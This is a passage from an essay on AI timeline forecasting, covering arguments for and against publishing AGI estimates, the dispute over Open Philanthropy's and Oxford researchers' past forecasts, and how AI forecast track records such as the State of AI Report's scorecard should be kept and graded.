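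Yudkowsky follows a similar rule. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his example of a technique that might make AI cheaper was "mixture of experts", in which developers train a network in pieces and combine them. He said he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had thought it promising. Many leading models have since used it. His remark almost certainly did no harm, because specialists already knew about the technique. But it shows that the rule is hard to follow, since even a careful person can misjudge which ideas are both important and unknown to the people building AI.

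Others in the 2019 discussion said that a forecaster could still publish the probabilities, and could also say how much of the estimate came from technical arguments they wouldn't reveal and how much from general evidence they would. They added that secret reasoning about the future is quite likely to be wrong, and that sharing a wrong idea is less dangerous than sharing a correct one. The MIRI employee mostly agreed with this last point.

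But publishing a conclusion without the reasoning can also reveal information. The American government justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, though the figures didn't support this. According to the MIRI employee, Soviet planners concluded that the Shuttle must have a secret purpose and built a copy to be ready. The Shuttle had no secret purpose, but if a respected researcher with no public argument suddenly announced a median two years away, competitors might start looking for what the researcher knew and find it.

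### What an employer allows

Kokotajlo ended "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021 by promising a sequel about 2027 and beyond. OpenAI hired him about a year later, and while there he was "limited in his ability to speculate publicly", according to Astral Codex Ten. The sequel appeared as *AI 2027* only after he had left. When he resigned in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, which 80,000 Hours says put millions of dollars in equity at risk. A scenario in which the leading AI company loses control of its product might well have broken such an agreement, even though the agreement wouldn't have banned forecasting.

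Employers have some legitimate reasons for these limits. Outsiders may mistake an employee's guess for the company's plan, and the reasoning behind it may include trade secrets. But Amodei and Altman give dates in interviews, and OpenAI publishes its research targets. A company that lets its executives forecast but restricts its researchers is choosing which of its employees' timelines the public hears. Outsiders should therefore be careful about treating executives' dates as representative of employees' views, since those who disagree may not be free to say so.

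Some people keep their views private to protect their job prospects. The MIRI employee described a student who hopes to become a government policy analyst and hides an unusual view in case it counts against them later. The student can't explain this in public either, because saying that they are hiding their views on a subject would do much the same damage.

### Anchoring other people

People can adopt an influential person's estimate instead of thinking for themselves. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher whose centre had a grant from Open Philanthropy recalled asking one of the funder's employees for their view on a question. The employee declined to answer, so that grantees wouldn't fit their beliefs to the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that the centre's staff were opinionated enough to resist that influence.

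Yudkowsky also thinks that filling a long forecasting report with alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty makes readers trust it more, even when the doubts should have led the author to throw it away. This is an argument for withholding reasoning as well as dates, or at least for writing less of it.

The danger is real, because ten people who copy one estimate provide only as much evidence as one person. But if a funder stays silent, grantees will still anchor on what they guess it thinks from its grants, its publications and gossip, and those with the best connections will guess best. The researcher also thought that people deferred to Open Philanthropy more because they considered its staff good thinkers than because it had money, and that many rationalists defer to Yudkowsky in the same way. A simple remedy is for everyone to write down their own estimate before the influential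 person reveals theirs, which only requires that person to keep quiet for an afternoon.

### Fear of a miss

Some people keep their estimates private because a wrong date would embarrass them or discredit their cause. Yudkowsky objected to the title "AI 2027" for this reason, and some critics do use revised dates against forecasters. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, an essay on the Internet of Bugs blog, cites the AI 2027 group's statement that its timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. The essay treats this as proof that no evidence could change such people's predictions: "they just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct."

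The group's statement was true, and predicted dates should change in response to new evidence. But keeping the dates private would have strengthened the critic's complaint, because the passage of time can't prove an undated warning wrong. There is also little evidence that audiences punish missed predictions, as the careers of Musk and Hinton suggest. Forecasters who still fear a miss can publish a probability, which one uneventful year can't refute, instead of moving their date towards the consensus or saying nothing.

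### Not worth the trouble

Brundage argued in 2022 that people concerned about AI were overrating the value of work on timelines. He thought surveys and reports had already persuaded most open-minded readers that AGI this century was plausible, and that more of them wouldn't persuade the rest. Almost everything he wanted done, such as better risk assessment, more cooperation between developers and the start of serious regulation, was worth doing whether AGI was ten or forty years away. He and his colleagues had also been confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, but this "didn't help us prepare *that* much".

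The best reply to Brundage's post came from a commenter who considered funding. If a safety measure would pay off only if AGI arrived within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the amount worth spending on the measure. Timelines matter for slow projects too. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year and the median is 20 years away, a technology that takes 30 years to develop has about a 35% chance of being ready first. If the median is 60 years away, the chance is about 71%, so the project is worth twice as much. Brundage replied that he would mention large funding decisions as a prominent exception if he rewrote the post.

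Brundage's argument is also about how people should spend their time, and it has little bearing on what to do with an estimate that already exists. Someone who already has a median can publish it in one sentence. The researcher who argued with Open Philanthropy's employee goes further than Brundage and thinks discussing timelines often does harm because it polarizes people and wastes time. But when the subject came up, the researcher still said which evidence they would rely on if forced to give an opinion.

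### Taylor's case against secrecy

Jessica Taylor, who once worked at MIRI, published the best-known attack on this kind of privacy, "The AI Timelines Scam", in July 2019. She argued that people gain money and attention by claiming that AGI is near, and that social pressure discourages experts from contradicting them. She was especially suspicious of a story she had heard in conversations about AI risk. According to this story, other people will build AGI soon and won't make it safe, so "we" must build it first and discuss strategy in private to avoid giving the others the wrong ideas.

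These claims make each other harder to check. The urgency is a reason to hand over resources now, without the usual checks, and the secrecy is a reason not to show anyone the evidence for the urgency. An honest group with a real secret would say the same things as a group that had fooled itself, so an outsider who funds one will also fund the other. Taylor didn't think the people involved had to be lying. When a commenter objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a "scam", she answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its operator knows what it is.

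Commenters pointed out several weaknesses. The one who disliked "scam" thought she could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. Another said that most AI researchers considered long timelines more respectable, and that those who remembered earlier funding cuts feared hype. A third applied her reasoning to universities and think tanks, which benefit when a new technology seems to need expert guidance. Her evidence included social media posts by researchers criticising Gary Marcus, a sceptic of deep learning. One of those researchers said she had quoted him slightly out of context, and she added a note linking to his explanation.

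The sharpest disagreement was about whether anyone can honestly ask for trust without giving reasons. Taylor's side accepted secrecy for some technical details but not for strategy, since the public has good grounds to distrust people who want it to stay ignorant. One reader replied that this distrust punishes anyone who really knows something dangerous, who must either reveal it or lose their reputation. Even explaining why it is dangerous may reveal it. Taylor's side suggested showing the secret to an intermediary trusted by both parties, who could then report how dangerous it was. The MIRI employee wondered whether such people exist, since the usual candidates are trusted partly because of their own private information.

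The essay's scepticism about AI has held up poorly since 2019. Six years later, one participant admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and thought that the enthusiasts had been right at the crudest level. But Taylor could be wrong about how fast AI would advance and still be right that outsiders had no way of telling. One of her examples was a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected extremely advanced AI within ten years. That deadline is about 2029, so it is too early to judge their prediction.

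### What outsiders lose

Outsiders can't correct a forecast they haven't seen. titotal found mistakes in the AI 2027 group's model, and Grace found the misread column in Armstrong and Sotala's audit, because both groups had published their work. People who share their reasoning only with a small circle get corrections only from its members, who have often read the same things and may miss the same mistakes.

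A participant in the 2019 discussion listed other drawbacks of keeping timelines private. Safety researchers with mistaken timelines may choose the wrong projects. Newcomers have to reconstruct arguments that others have already worked through and guess whom to trust. Groups struggle to coordinate around a belief that nobody will state, and AI researchers outside the safety community have less reason to take it seriously.

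Keeping estimates private also makes the public ones less representative. Another commenter thinks that the people who best understand how AGI might work are mostly either worried about speeding it up or hoping to build it first, and that neither group wants to explain its reasoning. If so, the published arguments come disproportionately from people who know less or who are seeking funds. The commenter is only guessing about who knows most, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that a consensus of public forecasts reflects what the best-informed people believe.

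After Yudkowsky criticised Open Philanthropy's published timelines, a commenter called it bad manners to attack other people's clear predictions without having made any. Oliver Habryka reasonably defended Yudkowsky, saying that his "well before 2050" was a real prediction and that critics could fault him only for not being more specific.

I think a critic can show that a forecaster's argument is bad without offering a rival date, just as an engineer can point out a crack in a bridge without designing another one. But a critic who later claims to have been more accurate than the forecaster needs a forecast to compare. Otherwise only the person who published can be shown to be wrong, and everyone would do best to wait for someone else to publish first.

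### The date, the probability and the reasoning

A forecaster can withhold one part of an estimate and publish the others, though much of this debate treats privacy as all or nothing. The table shows how far each reason supports withholding each part.

| Reason | Bare date | Probability | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers are worse than intuitions | Strongly | Strongly | Not at all |
| Early dates distress people | Strongly | Somewhat | Somewhat |
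| Competitors will join in | If it is early | If it is high | Only what makes AI look attractive |
| Others could build AGI from it | Rarely | Rarely | The technical part |
| An employer forbids it | Depends on the employer | Depends on the employer | Strongly, for trade secrets |
| Others will copy it | Until they have made their own | Until they have made their own | Until they have made their own |
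| A miss would be costly | Strongly | Weakly | Not at all |
| Timelines are overrated | Weakly | Weakly | If writing it up takes a long time |

If any part of a forecast is dangerous to publish, it is usually the reasoning, but accountability depends mostly on the probability. In 2021 Yudkowsky published thousands of words of reasoning and no year, so readers could argue with him at once but will never be able to score him precisely. A LessWrong commenter had for several years been predicting AGI in about 2027, but admitted to being in "the annoying category" of people who won't publish their full reasons. Another user was still able to offer three-to-one odds, in reputation points, that events in 2026–2028 wouldn't go as described.

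Only three things give a forecaster a lasting reason to hide a probability from everyone: worry about competitors, worry about distress, and some employers' rules. These reasons apply mainly when the probability of early AGI is high, and even then the forecaster could seal the estimate and reveal it later. One reader of the story about the 2018 talk wished more people would do this.

### Is "I don't know" an answer?

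"I don't know" can be a serious position. Yudkowsky thinks it was the right response to Moravec's prediction, because people could infer almost nothing about when AGI would arrive from the trend in computing power. When readers criticised him in 2025 for offering no timeline of his own, he repeated that saying "I don't know" is better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff".

Ignorance about when AGI will arrive doesn't remove the need for a probability or determine what it should be. Spreading the chance of AGI over as long a period as possible implies great confidence that it won't arrive soon, even though it may seem modest. Yudkowsky imagines a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away, on the grounds that our species has already gone about that long without building AGI. If the yearly chance is constant, this forecaster is about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years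 (0.5^(1,000/50,000) ≈ 0.986), and very few people who say "I don't know" believe anything like that.

When someone says they don't know when AGI will arrive, a listener can still ask whether they would be surprised if it arrived within five years, or if it hadn't arrived in fifty. The writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He claimed no precise knowledge, but his statement can be checked. The first half has proved correct, and the second can be judged after 2030. Someone who can't say what would surprise them may never have thought about it, which is a respectable answer. But "I don't know" is an evasion if they are also telling a government to act within three years or a funder to ignore the issue.

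Behaviour is a poor guide to someone's median timeline, though people sometimes try to infer a hidden estimate from it. A patient may take antibiotics for a 5% chance of Lyme disease without believing they have it. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and thinks their work is five times as valuable if it does. The early case contributes 1.0 to the value of the work (0.2 × 5), and all later cases contribute 0.8 (0.8 × 1). The researcher should spend most of their time preparing for AGI within ten years, even though they think it is 80% likely to take longer.

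The reason someone gives for refusing to share an estimate often reveals more than the refusal itself. A person who expected AGI in 2150 would not need to worry that the date would frighten people, attract competitors or expose a method that was about to work. When the speakers in 2018 asked for secrecy, they gave away their view to everyone in the room. A refusal fully conceals a forecast only if the forecaster would refuse whatever the date was, and has said so before anyone had a reason to ask.

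Criticizing a forecast can also commit the critic to one. By his own 2025 account, Yudkowsky replied to the Open Philanthropy report that nobody knew the date, but that if people insisted on a direction, its timelines were too long. He has also left more specific clues about his own timeline. In 2017 he bet Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, though at least one reader regards this as a joke. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. A commenter who read "fair chance" as 50% calculated a median date of late 2028 for the end of humanity, but the phrase could as easily mean 30% or 70%.

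"Well before 2050" is the firmest of these statements, but it still gives little basis for judging Yudkowsky's forecast. If he meant a 60% chance of AGI by 2050, its arrival by then would favour him by 1.2 to one over a forecaster who said exactly 50%, and its absence would count against him by 1.25 to one. If he meant 90%, the ratios would be 1.8 to one and five to one. He says he has never worked out which figure is closer to what he believes.

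## Judging estimates that were disclosed years later

In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of having let a bad AI timeline guide its grants for years. The date he objected to came from a public report. Several people replied that the funder's staff and their colleagues at Oxford had privately expected AI much sooner, and one of them published eight dates he had collected in 2017. Readers then had to decide which estimates to judge, and whether to credit someone for a forecast that outsiders had never seen.

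### The public estimate

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to work out when human-level AI would arrive. The draft she released gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander pointed out that the organisation called the draft "informal", although it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

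Cotra estimated when somebody could afford the computing power to train such a system. She started from a colleague's estimate that the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumed AI would need ten times as many. Her three estimates for training a network of that size ranged from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ operations, depending on how long the AI has to wait to find out whether it did a task well. She based three more on a human childhood (10²⁴ operations), the information in the genome (10³³) and the whole of animal evolution (10⁴¹). At 2020 prices, 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. But she expected better methods to halve the requirement every two or three years, the price of computing to halve about every two and a half, and AI budgets to grow. She weighted the six estimates and looked for the year when budgets would cover the cost.

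The spreadsheet's answer depends heavily on judgement. Alexander changed several assumptions to suit his own views and got a median of about 2065, while Kokotajlo made his own adjustments and got about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people who can get either 2030 or 2050 from a method don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

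In 2022, Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 2036.

### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argued that views like Cotra's had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding, and that the organisation had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He recalled staff telling him in person that her report was representative, and that MIRI, which he co-founded, should expect Open Philanthropy to judge its applications on roughly that basis. This gave him a personal stake in the question. He had been making the charge in private, and he thought it fair to let insiders contradict him before he published it in full.

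He asked them for evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with medians under 30 years had controlled substantial funding or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such a view. Tolerating dissenters or inviting them to give talks was not enough. In a later reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he explained that ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable, so anyone who adopted one afterwards might only have been responding to other people's reactions.

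He also gave no credit for public statements that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared them to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of sinking within a week while others shout for the lifeboats. The comparison assumes that everyone can already see the ship is sinking, which was the point in dispute in 2020.

### What the insiders said

A researcher whose centre had received Open Philanthropy money conceded that, if one had to ascribe a single belief to the organisation around 2020, it would be a median timeline of about 30 years. But the researcher said this had made little difference to technical grants, because people almost always prefer to prepare for AI arriving early, when their work is more likely to change the outcome.

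Another commenter went further, saying that many of the staff had medians under 30 years and that most of the AI safety money had probably gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous AI than the public estimates implied. A funder that planned only for AI more than 30 years away would have made very different grants. The commenter gave this as an impression, without a breakdown of the grants, but did cite Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that his belief in at least a 10% chance of such AI within 20 years was important to how highly Open Philanthropy prioritised the subject.

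Karnofsky, who oversaw this work from 2016 to 2022, said his 2021 forecast was the best public record of what he had believed for several years. Its median was 2060, eight years later than Cotra's, which supports Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with her tended to expect AI later. By December 2025, Karnofsky thought AI would more likely than not arrive by about 2031. His median was now nearly thirty years earlier than in 2021, and he accepted that his old timeline might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

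Karnofsky denied that a bad prediction proves a bad decision. A trader can decide whether to buy a share, and how to limit the risk, without fully forecasting its price. He said he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AI was ten, five or three years away. As he remembered it, many people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for technical research and less effort on policy, and he thought following their advice would often have been worse.

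Yudkowsky replied that researchers know what their funder believes. If a funder says AI is probably distant and harmless but pays for some papers just in case, he expects the papers to do more harm than good. This is a reasonable worry about any dominant funder, but commenters disputed his example, in which a funder hires superforecasters and they give AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They said the forecasts he seemed to mean, from the 2022 tournament, implied at least 5%. They also said superforecasters had expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's own staff, so they were hardly telling the funder what it believed. Yudkowsky suggested that the funder might have signalled that it wanted to hear that progress would be slower, but he accepted that the forecasters might simply have been bad at predicting AI.

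The evidence on publicity is a little better. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, which pointed to shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT. A person who helped build Davidson's model said that it had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021, and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT appeared. This counts against the suspicion that the organisation waited until such views were safe, and is good evidence that nobody changed the conclusion to suit the mood after ChatGPT. The report still doesn't pass Yudkowsky's test, because keeping a model in a spreadsheet doesn't publicise it. Cotra's 2022 revision was public before ChatGPT and put her median under 20 years away, but it was a forum post by a staff member, which Yudkowsky had ruled out in advance.

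### Which estimate was the organisation's?

Open Philanthropy has written that it deliberately gives major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers when choosing causes and grants. An organisation run this way may have no single view on AI timelines. One commenter concluded that nobody can talk coherently about what it "believed".

That is a fair description of how it worked, but outsiders couldn't average the opinions of its staff. They had Cotra's report, and if Yudkowsky's memory is right, staff told them to treat it as representative. I think an organisation should answer for the accuracy of a forecast it publishes unless it publishes a different one or clearly says it disagrees. Calling a report a draft is a weak disclaimer when the organisation is the field's largest funder. Yudkowsky said he probably wouldn't have objected to a label such as "Obviously wrong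 but maybe somebody builds on it someday", but few organisations would describe their own research that way.

If most staff members privately expected AI well before 2052 and let readers think otherwise, they misled people, however sensible their grants were. The discussion doesn't establish that they did. One participant recalled that Cotra wrote in her report's footnotes that advisers she respected had shorter timelines. If so, careful readers had some warning. But the 2018 speakers who asked their audience to keep short timelines confidential were close to Open Philanthropy, and at least some of the difference between public and private views seems to have been deliberate.

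A reader should judge grants by whether they were sensible given what the funder knew. A funder can rationally spend most of its money on a scenario it considers unlikely, so the defenders can't use the grants to show that the staff's medians were early. For the same reason, Yudkowsky can't use Cotra's median to show that the grants were bad. If the defenders are right about where the money went, they have answered the complaint about funding, but the grants still gave no warning to people who planned their careers around 2052.

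### Eight dates from 2017

Yudkowsky's charge also covered Oxford's effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that the philosopher Toby Ord was a better example of Oxford opinion than he was. MacAskill recalled that Ord's median estimate in 2017 was 15 years, or 2032.

The next day Ord gave the dates in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. In 2017 he had run an exercise with well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each participant drew a curve showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each year, without seeing anyone else's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these is 2034, which was also Ord's date and two years later than MacAskill remembered.

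Six of the eight dates were less than 30 years away, so Yudkowsky was wrong about what this group believed. But the exercise was private, so it can't show what anyone promoted. A commenter found evidence closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for, a 2017 report for the Finnish foreign ministry, written with the institute's cooperation. It cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, 23 years ahead. The report was relaying other people's estimates and warned that they were unreliable, but it did give a government a date less than 30 years away.

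Ord thought the eight medians had "held up well". Only one of those dates had passed by then, and it was a miss, because 2024 ended without AGI by most definitions. The other seven have no outcome yet, so "held up" can only mean that they are close to what people expect now, which depends on which people are asked. In the table, "late" means that the older date is later than the current estimate.

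| Current median used as the standard | Oxford median, 2034 | Cotra's median, 2052 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's group, around the end of 2027 | 7 years late | 25 years late |
| Metaculus, 2032 | 2 years late | 20 years late |
| Ord, 2038 | 4 years early | 14 years late |
| Matthew Barnett, 2045 | 11 years early | 7 years late |
| LEAP experts, 2050 if AGI arrives this century | 16 years early | 2 years late |

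The Oxford date is closer by the first three standards, and Cotra's by the last two. The milestones also differ. Barnett, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, still considers a median around 2050 reasonable for Cotra's own milestone, which requires AI to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year. Ord's 2038, from his essay *Broad Timelines*, is for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He told Wiblin (2026) that he chose this milestone because it marks the deadline for making AI safe. If he meant something similar by AGI in 2017, he now thinks his estimate then was slightly too early.

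Judging the estimates by today's opinion is still better than nothing, because people have seen eight or nine more years of progress since the exercise. But they have all seen the same progress and could all be wrong in the same way. titotal reminded Yudkowsky that nobody yet knows whether the old timelines were bad, since AGI hasn't arrived, and the same caution applies to calling them good.

Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining the predicted event hasn't happened yet". His own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, so even if AGI arrived in exactly 2034, we would learn little about his accuracy from his 2017 median and would need his full probability distribution to judge it.

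### Can a private estimate earn credit later?

The main danger with late disclosure is that people may reveal only the estimates that turned out to be accurate. Suppose a hundred people each privately pick a year at random between 2025 and 2074. Whenever AGI arrives in that period, about ten of them will be within two years of the right date. If only those ten come forward, the public will see ten apparently excellent forecasters and won't know about the other ninety.

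Ord's disclosure is much better than that. He listed every median, including 2024, which had already failed, and 2079, which now looks very late. He also worked from the curves, not from memory. MacAskill's error about Ord's date shows why using the curves matters, though he was only two years out. But Ord didn't attach names to the other medians, and outsiders can't tell whether other groups ran similar exercises and kept quiet about worse results. He also chose to publish when the dates looked good. I would give the group some credit for its judgement, but less than if it had published in 2017.

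An estimate disclosed years later should get no credit for having informed the public. Someone choosing a career in 2018 couldn't use Ord's median of 2034, because he hadn't published it, and nobody could point out a mistake in his reasoning. Cotra's date may turn out to be less accurate, but her report gave people a method to examine. Kokotajlo, who expected AI much sooner, called the report the best thing anyone had written on the subject, and he regards his own work as building on it. Habryka finds that view odd and thinks Kokotajlo's later models obviously don't build on hers.

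Yudkowsky's cut-off at ChatGPT is sensible for deciding who had more foresight, since it is easy to hold a view once it is popular. But he goes too far in saying that a median before 2055 can no longer earn significant credit. LEAP's median expert still gives 2050, and people who now give 2028 and 2045 disagree by enough for one of them to earn a great deal of credit.

### The same test for Yudkowsky

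One critic thought it wasn't obvious that Cotra's timeline had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. The critic inferred from Yudkowsky's 2017 bet with Caplan and his 2022 remark about kindergarten that his median date for human extinction was between 2028 and 2030.

Cotra had forecast a different event, so the critic converted her estimate of about 2050 into a date of roughly 2056 for AI that could kill everyone and then run the economy. By the critic's comparison, Yudkowsky's forecast would do better than Cotra's if such AI came before 2037, and worse if it came later. The critic gave a 55% chance that it would come by 2037 and so considered Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

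The critic could have done almost every step of this comparison differently. The critic didn't explain the choice of 2037, and using the actual halfway point between 2029 and 2056, which is between 2042 and 2043, would put Yudkowsky further ahead. But the comparison also sets a remark from December 2022 against a 2020 estimate that Cotra had already revised. Using her 2022 median would move the halfway point several years earlier, which would favor Cotra.

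The kindergarten remark is also a strange basis for an early median, because Yudkowsky had begun by saying that he wanted to pour cold water on the excitement about ChatGPT, and guessed that AGI would take "*surprisingly* long from here". The critic acknowledged that both statements were partly jokes, but argued that people who joke shouldn't get an advantage over people who write 100-page reports. Another commenter objected that the only question was whether Yudkowsky had predicted 2028–2030, and that believing he had was neither a reward nor a punishment.

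Yudkowsky pointed to his reply to Cotra, in which he said that nobody knew the date but hers was too late. The critic replied that Yudkowsky had also repeatedly called people who expected AGI around 2050 fools, which would be very unfair if AGI came after 2037, and had hardly ever pushed back against the most aggressive dates. This is a better argument than the one from the jokes, because a person who attacks only late dates, and says the attack was clearly correct in retrospect, is claiming to know something about timing.

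A passage from around 2013, apparently by Yudkowsky, gives his median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, as about 2035 and his colleague Carl Shulman's as about 2080. The author adds that neither of them could time it to within a decade, but that the gap between their "I don't knows" was too large to ignore. When a reader asked about the dates, he considered deleting them and saying only that the two medians were 45 years apart. If Yudkowsky wrote the passage, it is much better evidence of his past views than a joke about kindergarten. It also shows that someone can sincerely say "I don't know" and still have a median.

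It is fair to judge people by what they imply, provided critics use the weakest claim that makes sense of the person's words, ask whether they have understood it correctly, and treat both sides' statements the same way. By that standard, Yudkowsky committed himself to the view that 2050 was too late, but not to 2028. He accepted that there was "a certain justice" in people demanding at least a direction from him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued more broadly that he had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later wrote that a second version would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to him or defend it more explicitly.

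If AGI arrives early, it will still be hard to say how much credit Yudkowsky deserves, because nobody knows whether the probability he gave that outcome was closer to 20% or 80%. Cotra's report implied roughly a 10% chance of transformative AI between 2025 and 2036. If it arrives in those years, someone who gave them 20% will outscore her by one bit, and someone who gave them 80% will outscore her by three.

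Yudkowsky has occasionally given a number, which makes his forecast easy to judge. He put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16%. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, put it at 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's by one bit on a logarithmic score.

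## How a track record should be kept

Yudkowsky's 16% forecast was easy to judge because the olympiad has a fixed date and its own standard for a gold medal. AGI has neither, so whoever keeps a track record of AGI forecasts has to set a standard for its arrival, preferably before anyone knows the outcome.

### From a remark to an entry

A record-keeper should enter every forecast when its author makes it, including the dull ones, because people remember their old opinions badly. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) points out that when a field moves this quickly, it is hard to recall what seemed impossible a few years ago. The entry should quote the exact words, since a paraphrase can easily turn "could" into "will". When forecasters change their minds, the record-keeper should add a dated line and leave the old one in place. A judge can then score the forecast that stood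 on each day and average the scores, so that someone who moves to 95% a week before the event gets little credit for it.

Suppose a researcher says on a podcast in December 2026 that "we'll have AGI in a few years". Nobody could fairly mark that wrong in any particular year. With the researcher's help, a record-keeper could turn it into this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and source | 5 December 2026, with a link to the recording |
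| Original words | "We'll have AGI in a few years" |
| Milestone | AI working without human help completes at least 90 of 100 remote work projects as well as a professional would |
| Test | Judges draw the projects at random from 20 occupations. Each would take a professional about a week. Clients rate the results without knowing who did the work |
| Probability | 15% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031, 75% by the end of 2036 |
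| Judges | The researcher picks one, a critic picks another, and those two pick a third |
| Void if | Governments stop companies from training more capable AI for over a year |
| Interim indicator | 60% chance that AI completes at least 50 of the projects by the end of 2028 |
| Revisions | Added below with a date and a reason |

The interim indicator serves the same purpose as Greenblatt's checks on Anthropic, but here the forecaster has chosen it. She should also say in advance how the result would change her main forecast. Suppose she gives the indicator a 60% chance of success. If she would raise her 2031 probability to 70% after a success and lower it to 20% after a failure, those numbers are consistent with a current forecast of 50%, because 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If she would instead stay at 50% after a failure, her current forecast should be 62%.

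This milestone is narrower than what most people mean by AGI. It leaves out physical work, and a system could pass the test without having an original scientific idea. The researcher may object that she meant something grander, but it is much better to have that argument in 2026 than in 2031. Somebody would also have to agree to pay for the test.

### Sixty-nine forecasts without a probability

Benaich's annual report meets more of these standards than most public records. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 of its own forecasts graded since 2018, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report publishes each forecast before the outcome, grades it about a year later and explains the verdict, so readers can check the grading.

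None of the scorecard's forecasts has a probability attached, so nobody can measure the authors' calibration. A 48% hit rate would show almost perfect calibration if they gave each forecast about a 50% chance, but serious overconfidence if they were 80% sure of each. Benaich's *Full Reference for LLMs* lists "partial-credit calibration" among the scorecard's features, but giving half marks for a partial hit doesn't measure calibration.

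The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of their forecasts are about unlikely events. Some were, but others were fairly safe, such as the 2024 forecast that Nvidia's challengers would fail to make a meaningful dent in its market position.

The grading is also generous in places. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a hit to a forecast that small AI models would match a record score of 90.88% on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters. The model cited as proof scored 89.53% and had about a fifth of the parameters. The report gives another hit to a forecast that an AI-generated song would reach the American top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024, citing one song released before the forecast and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

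A third hit depends on a change of wording. In 2023 the authors predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. That version still appears in a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, where traders at one point gave it a 31% chance. In the following year's report, the authors broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds" and counted the prediction as a hit. A note in the scorecard discloses the change, although the authors say elsewhere that they never edit the original wording. Counting these three hits as misses would lower the hit rate from 48% to 43%.

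The authors judged some forecasts too early. They gave a partial hit to a forecast that regulators would investigate an AI media company over the 2024 American election, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time." They gave another to a forecast that opposition to data centres would sway the 2026 midterms, a month before anyone voted. Both forecasts should have stayed open. "AGI 2027" may also be judged too early, because the report usually comes out in October, with almost three months of the year left.

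Benaich runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in how people see the field and in his own reputation. There is no sign that this distorted the grades, and he published plenty of misses. An outside judge would still make the record more convincing, and adding a probability to each forecast would take a few minutes a year.

### Records that choose their entries afterwards

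Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people. Elon Musk has six, more than anyone else. The list includes only failures, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate for Musk or anyone else. That would also require the total number of predictions each person made, since six misses out of seven is a much worse record than six out of sixty.

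Keenable also notes that only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. This is weak evidence that forecasters are too optimistic because, as with the failures that Armstrong and Sotala counted, nobody can show that a predicted AGI date is too late until AGI arrives. The list also includes some forecasts that committed the forecaster to little. For example, Amodei said that AI "may" write essentially all code within twelve months, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind explicitly gave a probability. Keenable admits that it graded only the early end of the range Legg thought plausible.

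The State of AI Report makes the opposite selection on a page about its own forecasts that came true, but unlike Keenable, it links to the full record.

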